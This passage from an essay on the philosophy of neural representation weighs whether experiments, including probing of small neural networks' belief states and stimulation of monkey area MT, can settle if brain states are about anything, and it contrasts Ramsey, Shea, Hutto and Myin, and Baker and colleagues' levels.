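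Researchers can inspect and alter every part of an artificial neural network, which makes the remaining problem easier to see. In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues trained small networks to predict the next symbol in sequences produced by a process with hidden states. An ideal observer who knew the process would update a probability distribution over those states after each symbol, and the researchers could recover these distributions from the networks' activity with a linear decoder. Baker and colleagues would place that finding at Level 2. For language models, they say a claim at Level 3 requires showing that changes to the internal states alter the output in predictable ways. Researchers can run as many such tests as they like on a small network, but knowing every connection in it could still leave open whether its "beliefs" are about anything. Different hidden processes can produce exactly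 the same sequences, so the symbols alone don't determine which hidden states those beliefs would be about.

### What is left to argue about

Experiments can show whether a system combines a prior with evidence, whether it uses the result, and whether it can do so when what it estimates is absent. They can therefore show whether a state meets Ramsey's demand that a representation do a representation's job. They can also show whether a correlation helps a system achieve one of Shea's task functions. Such results could refute many particular claims about representation. If stimulating MT had not affected the monkeys' judgements, for example, it would have been much harder to maintain that MT activity represents motion for the monkey.

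Experiments can't tell us whether meeting such conditions is enough for a state to be about something, because neither side has made a prediction that the other would reject. Hutto and Myin could accept every result on the light prior and still say that the observers' visual systems respond to light in a flexible, well-adapted way, without content. A defender of the estimation claim could accept the same results and say that the states that produced them would have represented the light even if nothing had ever used those states.

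Baker and colleagues doubt that it matters which of the three levels describes "real" representation. They contrast representation with pain, because whether an animal really feels pain makes a serious difference to its welfare. They argue that neuroscientists can choose whichever notion of representation suits their research and then ask whether the brain has the structure it describes. This is sensible advice for neuroscientists, but it gives critics of the estimation claim no reason to adopt Level 1 rather than a more demanding notion.
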